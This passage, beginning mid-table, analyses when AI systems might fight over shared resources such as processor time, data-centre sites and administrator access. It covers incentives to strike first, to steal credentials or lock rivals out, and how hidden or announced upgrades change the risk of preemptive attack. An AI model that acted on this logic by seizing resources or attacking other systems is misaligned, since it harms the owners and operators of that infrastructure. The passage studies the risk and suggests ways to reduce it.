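| Data that both can copy | One system's use leaves just as much for the other | Very low |
| Money | It is easy to divide and can compensate a rival for other losses | Low |
| Processor time by the hour | Rivals can share it in small amounts and adjust the shares often | Low to moderate |
| A large site with a grid connection | It is hard to divide, and control of it can shift the balance for years | Moderate to high |
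| Administrator access to shared machines | The holder can lock others out, so striking first may be decisive | High |

The incentive to attack also depends on how much value the attack would destroy. Bombing a data centre destroys much of its value, while stealing the password leaves the processors running. If an attack would destroy only 5 per cent of the value, a patient rival may have a reason to attack before its own chance of winning falls by just over 5 percentage points. Security that makes attacks likely to fail and backups that let the victim recover would reduce this incentive, as would legal penalties if investigators could identify the attacker.

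The risk of conflict should be highest when two systems could each always use more of the same resource and no common owner or court has authority over them. A coding assistant and a route planner could meet these conditions even though their tasks differ, while two coding assistants with the same owner would not. The risk also rises when one system could use the other's hardware more profitably than the other can and needs nothing else from it. Two systems that provide each other with services they cannot easily replace have more to lose from conflict.

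Steady and equal improvement should be the safest growth pattern. A sudden upgrade that a rival can see coming is more dangerous, particularly if both sides plan far ahead and the upgrade makes one of them much better at attack or defence. The side about to fall behind has more reason to start the fight, even if it is currently stronger. An upgrade that only helps a route planner find shorter routes should matter much less, unless the savings pay for something that changes the balance of power.

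When a system upgrades in secret, its rival gets no warning that could prompt an early attack. However, the rival may mistakenly keep demanding a share of resources that reflects the old balance of power, and the upgraded system may be unable to prove its new strength without revealing how it would win. Announcing upgrades in advance is therefore safest when paired with a binding offer, such as a guaranteed share of processor time for the side that is falling behind.
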